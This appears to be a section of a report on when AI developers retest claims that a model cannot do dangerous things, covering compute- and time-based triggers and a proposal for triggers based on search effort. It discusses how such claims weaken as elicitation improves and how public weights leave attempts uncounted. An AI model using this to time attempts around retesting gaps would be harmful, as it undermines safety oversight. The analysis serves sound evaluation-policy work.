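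### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

Few inability claims come with an expiry date, but developers have rules about when to test again. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic first makes a quick assessment of whether a model needs the full set of tests. A model needs them if it is notably more capable than the last model that went through them, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It also needs them once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The second rule covers the possibility that a claim weakens while the model stays the same. Anthropic measures those improvements in calendar time because it has no better measure of their effect.

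OpenAI had a simpler rule in late 2025. According to Axios, the company planned as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This reverses the usual presumption, because a clean finding for one model does not carry over to the next. Under Google DeepMind's rule, a clean finding also covers new models until the next regular tests. Astra came 29 days after a clean finding, so a rule like Google DeepMind's needs either a low threshold or very frequent tests.

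Barrett and colleagues gave their imaginary company the strictest terms: its safety claim lasts three months and covers one exact configuration of model, software and permissions. If the supplier replaces Gemini 2.5 with a newer version, the agent may not add code to the product until the company has checked the safety case again. Barrett and colleagues still list growth in ability within the three months as an unsolved challenge.

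Retesting triggers based on dates and model versions do not suit no-known-method claims, which weaken depending on how hard people search for a method. Claude's turnaround on seven-round AES, for example, took about a week and needed no change to the model, so neither a six-month deadline nor a new version number would have prompted a retest. A trigger tied to search effort might require a retest whenever a new prompting method or tool substantially raises an existing model's score on related tasks, or when attackers have made as many serious attempts as the testers did.

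The second condition could be met very soon. Suppose testers made 1,000 attempts to get a model to do something dangerous, and the model is then released in a product that handles a billion queries a day. If only one query in a million is a serious attempt at the same thing, users will make as many attempts on the first day as the testers did. The developer of a hosted model can at least look for those attempts and retest when one comes close to succeeding, but nobody can count them once the weights are public.
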